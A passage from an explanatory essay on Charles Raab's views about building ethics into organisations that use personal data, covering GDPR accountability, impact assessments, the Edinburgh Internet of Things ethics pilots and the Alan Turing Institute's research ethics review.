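The Data Ethics Group has no comparable claim. Its members could have influenced Leslie in meetings or by commenting on drafts, as advisory panels often do. But nobody involved has described such an exchange, and Leslie's guide, the one most likely to have benefited, credits a different part of the institute.

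## Raab's views on building ethics into research organisations

Between 2016 and 2021 Raab wrote several articles, alone and with others, about how organisations that use personal data should handle ethical questions, and he helped run an ethics body at his university. He thinks ethics should add to enforceable law without replacing it, and that organisations should be able to show others how they put their principles into practice.

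### Ethics as an addition to law

Raab came to ethics from studying regulation. In *The Governance of Privacy*, he and Colin Bennett sorted the ways of protecting personal data into international agreements, laws and regulators, self-regulation, and technical tools. In *Revisiting "The Governance of Privacy"* (Bennett and Raab, 2018), they found that these types had hardly changed in 15 years, but that the justification for them had come to rely more on accountability, risk, ethics and the value of privacy to society. They also treated the instruments as parts of one system, in which some support each other and others conflict. By that reasoning, an ethics committee should be judged by what it adds to existing laws and regulators.

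From early on, Raab was wary of the new emphasis on ethics. In an article on ethics and accountability, *Information Privacy* (Raab, 2017), he described a "turn" away from reliance on legal regulation. He looked critically at the ethical approaches of organisations preparing for new legal requirements, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and argued that some aspects of accountability needed more serious attention.

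He developed the argument with Hielke Hijmans, who heads the litigation chamber of Belgium's data protection authority. Hijmans and Raab (2021) argue in *Ethical Dimensions of the GDPR, AI Regulation, and Beyond* that nobody can apply data protection law mechanically. For example, the GDPR lets an organisation use personal data for its "legitimate interests", but only after weighing those interests against the rights of the people concerned. The law does not settle how much weight each side deserves. They want the weighing to include the benefits of privacy to society as well as to individuals. If patients do not trust a clinic to protect their data, they may give their doctors false information, which would make the records less useful for everyone.

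Critics of the turn to ethics say it helps organisations avoid regulation. A company can publish some principles, appoint a board and then argue that a new law is unnecessary. Hijmans and Raab concede much of this, writing that it is easy to show how businesses and governments disguise their plans with "cosmetic ethical wrappers". They answer that organisations must first obey the law, with fines for those that break it, and that ethics should stop them from doing only the legal minimum.

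They found a similar problem in legislation. The EU's AI Act was still a draft when they wrote. Its introductory sections mentioned values such as trustworthiness that were missing from the articles, which regulators would mainly enforce.

Hijmans and Raab's answer works well where a strong law already exists. It is weaker where there is none, because an ethics board may then be the only check on an organisation, and the organisation has most to gain from presenting the board as a substitute for legislation. They acknowledge part of the difficulty, finding it hard to imagine a regulator heavily fining a company for ignoring ethical considerations that the GDPR does not require, although a court might consider them in a compensation claim.

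Sylvie Delacroix, the law professor who gave evidence to the House of Lords alongside Raab, has worked on the same problem. In *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, Delacroix and Wagner (2021) looked for ways ethics and regulation could strengthen each other, and examined a Quebec bill as an ongoing attempt to connect the two.

### Accountability and impact assessment

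Under the GDPR, accountability means that an organisation must take the measures needed to comply with the law and be able to show that it has taken them. Hijmans and Raab add a wider duty to respect the principles behind the law and to explain one's conduct even when no rule requires it.

They distinguish this from responsibility, which concerns who is supposed to do what. A project manager may be responsible for a set of sensors without having to explain their use to anyone. For legal duties, the person who can demand an explanation is often a regulator. Who should be able to demand one for the wider ethical duties is much less clear, and this is the main gap in Raab's position.

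Impact assessment is one way to produce the explanation. In his March 2020 article, Raab called the debate about the ethics of AI "flourishing but confusing". He reviewed the available principles and frameworks, then turned to assessments that emphasise ethical and social questions. An assessment has an advantage over a list of principles because a team has to apply it to a particular project.

The standard data protection assessment concentrates on risks to individuals and on rights that lawyers can define, so it can miss harm to groups. Hijmans and Raab give the example of surveillance devices that capture some kinds of people more than others because of where they are placed. Such a system could be unfair even if each person's data were perfectly secure. Borrowing a question from Gary Marx, who has written on the ethics of surveillance, they ask whether an organisation uses a technique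 on everyone or only on people with less power to resist.

For this reason Hijmans and Raab favour ethical or social impact assessments, which cover a wider range of rights and values. Raab and David Wright had published a design for one such assessment, a "surveillance impact assessment", in 2012. The risk is that a broader assessment becomes a longer form. Hijmans and Raab note that the EU's expert group on AI produced a trial checklist of 60 questions and 69 sub-questions. Elsewhere in the article they warn against treating compliance as a checklist, and a team facing 129 questions would be tempted to do so.

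### Who should judge

Hijmans and Raab give organisations a large role in making ethical judgements, as part of their accountability. But they also want common standards, so that the same conduct is not acceptable in one company and forbidden in another. They want businesses and civil society to help write these standards, and they want the process kept at some distance from government, because protection from surveillance should not depend on who is in power or what most voters want.

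Hijmans and Raab doubt that data protection regulators, though they have the necessary independence, are fully equipped to set ethical standards alone. They suggest that ethics committees for a region, a country or an industry could develop standards, guide decisions in difficult cases and advise the regulators. They do not design such a system, so they leave open who would appoint the committees and whether anyone would have to follow the committees' advice.

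### The Edinburgh experiment

Raab had already seen how hard these questions are in practice. In early 2016 the University of Edinburgh was starting an initiative on the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning sensors and other objects that collect data and send it over a network. The university built a wireless network for these devices across most of the city, to support research and help run its own buildings. It also set up four "action groups", one of them on governance and ethics.

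*Ethical and Responsible IoT* (Domínguez, Klein and colleagues, 2020) describes the first two years. Raab was one of its four authors, three of whom formed the core of the ethics group, so this is an insiders' account, though a frank one. The University of Edinburgh's *Internet of Things Ethics and Governance* lists Raab as a co-investigator on the related research project, with James Stewart and Ewan Klein as principal investigators.

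The ethics group had to write its guidance while the first projects were already running. The authors call this "learning by doing" and describe three pilots.

The first began before the group was fully established. The university had moved several hundred staff into an open-plan building and wanted to know whether the meeting rooms and heating suited them. A project team attached sensors to the chairs in one meeting room and placed others near desks to measure light, temperature and humidity. The project manager recorded in a privacy impact assessment that the sensors would capture no personal data. The team emailed everyone in the building and put up a notice in the meeting room.

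That was enough by the usual standards of data protection. But when two members of the team interviewed staff, many said they had not understood what the project was for. They also worried that the sensors near their desks might be a first step towards monitoring across the university. This is good evidence for Raab's view that a privacy assessment is too narrow. The assessment may have been entirely accurate, but it did not address what staff feared their employer might do next.

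The library pilot addressed students' complaints that they could not find a free desk in the Main Library, which had over 2,000 study desks on eight floors. Staff first tried sensors on chairs and walls, but people stole or vandalised most of them. The library then counted people as they swiped their cards at the entrance, and used anonymised totals to show students how full the building was. The ethics group reviewed the privacy assessment for this system, and the library amended it as the group recommended.

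The totals did not solve the problem, partly because some students reserved desks by leaving their belongings on them. The library therefore proposed using Wi-Fi records of students' phones and laptops to find out which areas were busy, and a senior manager suggested doing the same in all the university's centrally managed study spaces. Students had connected their devices to get online and had not agreed to be counted. The reports would not name anyone, but some courses are so small that someone might identify students by combining the figures with other data.

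The ethics group recommended consulting students and staff. It rejected a questionnaire because the system was too complex to explain in an information sheet, and ran focus groups instead. It also asked the university to introduce the system in stages, with research first, then a pilot and an evaluation, and to decide in advance how much consultation any extension would need.

These discussions raised two difficulties. First, data protection law forbids organisations to collect more data than they need, but a team may briefly have to collect too much to find out how little is enough. Domínguez and colleagues wanted clearer guidance on when this is justified. Second, the university had ethical review for research and teaching but no formal equivalent for its own management and services. A manager who wanted to track students around the library would not have needed the ethics approval normally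 required of an academic with the same plan.

In the third pilot, CitySounds, researchers placed microphones in the Meadows, a public park beside the main campus, between November 2017 and April 2018. They wanted to record bats, birds and traffic, but the microphones could also pick up conversations. After consulting the ethics group and the university's data protection officer, the researchers put up leaflets, published their privacy assessment and created a complaints procedure. Before sharing any recordings, they selected clips without speech or scrambled the voices, and an outside expert tested the scrambling.

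The ethics group and others still thought the researchers had consulted too few park users. By the time they raised this, the project's outside funding had ended. The team also had no principled way to decide what a representative sample would be.

The group used this work to produce a list of nine principles and seven procedures, which it expected to revise. Domínguez and colleagues thought such a list would achieve little without training, advice and money. Training mattered because computing courses had traditionally taught little about the social effects of technology. Raab taught some of this himself in an October 2017 lecture to Edinburgh informatics students, which covered privacy, regulation and ethical codes.

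### Whether an ethics body needs power

By the time the article appeared in 2020, the ethics group was "in abeyance" because the university had reorganised its internal functions. The article did not claim that the group had succeeded, and said it was still hard to tell real influence from "busyness". It also said that such a group could not take control of projects from above and had to persuade people by being useful. The group drew some of its legitimacy from data protection law, which the university had to follow.

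Many critics say that ethics committees lack power, and the Edinburgh case supports them. The group did change a privacy assessment and shape a consultation through persuasion, but Raab and his co-authors did not explain how a body that depends on it can survive once its institution has other priorities. Their experience supports the claim that ethics works best as an addition to law, because the group had the most influence where its advice overlapped with legal duties.

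They also identified two motives for ethical review that can conflict, protecting people from harm and protecting the institution's reputation. An institution that cares mainly about its reputation will tend to ask how much risk it can accept, and will therefore set lower ethical standards.

### How the Turing reviewed its own research

The Turing gave its reviewers more formal powers than Edinburgh gave its ethics group. Kherroubi Garcia managed the Turing's research ethics committee, the Ethics Advisory Group, from April 2020 to January 2022, did the first review of every application, and designed a new process and questionnaire. These drew on David Leslie's 2019 guide and on *The Turing Way*, a shared handbook on research practice. The projects under review included the NHS COVID-19 app and an observatory for online harms.

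The Alan Turing Institute's *Turing Ethics Advisory Group practice application form* shows the kind of questions researchers had to answer. Turing Data Stories, a project that publishes worked examples of data analysis, filled it in. The questions are about consent, privacy and security, and any other "individual, societal or ecological harms". The last question is the most significant because it covers harm to people who never took part in the research.

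Many different contributors would write the stories, so the project could not describe each one in advance. Instead, it asked the committee to approve the project's own review process, in which authors would check their idea at the start and other contributors would check the finished story before publication. This was practical, but it meant the committee would rely on the judgement of people it did not supervise.

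The institute's board approved a more formal system in November 2021. The Alan Turing Institute's *Turing Research Ethics (TREx) Policy* (2025) describes the current version, in which a panel of three to nine members appears to have taken over the committee's work. Researchers complete two forms, and staff sort the applications by how much concern they are likely to cause. At least one reviewer then reads each complete application before the panel gives its opinion. Researchers must follow any reasonable conditions that the panel sets, but they do not have to follow its recommendations. The chief executive decides the most difficult cases after considering the panel's view.

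Binding conditions are an advantage over the Edinburgh arrangement, but the panel is less independent than Raab's idea of accountability suggests it should be. Its chair and vice-chair must be Turing employees, and so must most of its members where practical, counting people on secondment. It may, but need not, include outsiders and a member of the public. Its minutes are confidential, although its written opinions generally are not. The panel's leaders report once a year to the trustees' audit and risk committee, so most of the questioning happens inside the institute. The policy also combines the two motives that worried the Edinburgh authors, describing ethical review as part of risk management and "also the right thing to do".

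The link with data protection is closer to what Hijmans and Raab recommended. The institute's data protection manager can ask the panel for its opinion when unsure how to weigh the Turing's interests against those of individuals. To use data protection law's research exemption, researchers must also show that they are working within an ethical framework, so the law gives them a practical reason to seek ethical review.

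None of this shows that Raab influenced the system. The policy does not mention him or the Data Ethics Group, and Kherroubi Garcia credits Leslie's work and the Public Policy Programme. Raab does not appear to have commented publicly on the Turing's own arrangements.

### Harm beyond the research subject

Research ethics committees grew out of medicine, where the main danger was to the patients in a study. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) argues that this history leaves them badly prepared for AI. The report draws on workshops with 42 people from research institutions and on eight expert interviews. Committees usually review only research on human subjects, so a project that uses an existing public dataset may need no approval. When they do review a project, they ask how the researchers will treat participants and rarely consider what others might do with the results.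 For instance, research that claimed to identify gay people from images passed institutional review.

Raab has a good answer to this objection. For a decade before the report appeared, he had been calling for assessments that cover social harm, and the Turing's form included a direct question about it. The Turing's policy also extends beyond human subjects to most research by the institute's own staff, and to associated work that a reasonable person would be likely to question on ethical grounds. But it applies only to research, so it would not have closed the gap that the Edinburgh group found in the review of ordinary management decisions.

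Raab has less to offer on how ethics committees could get the expertise and time they need. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that committee members are often unpaid volunteers who may lack the training to judge AI projects. It recommended paying for their time, recruiting from more disciplines and including people the research could affect. Raab and his Edinburgh colleagues also asked for money and training but had no plan for making a university provide them.

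In their report, Petermann, Tempini and colleagues (2022) also recommend reviewing high-risk projects several times, because some harms become visible only after the work has begun, and they praise the Turing for doing this. Their praise is not independent, since the Turing was a partner in their project and Kherroubi Garcia co-wrote the report. The Turing's current policy also involves less repeated review than the praise suggests. It focuses mainly on approval before the research starts, and provides only that staff "may" check later whether researchers have met the panel's conditions.

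Repeated review would have helped in Edinburgh, where the project teams struggled to find the right moment to consult people. Users have little to react to before a team has built a prototype, and the design may be difficult to change afterwards. A committee that reviewed a project several times could catch both problems, but it would need several times as many hours from its volunteers.
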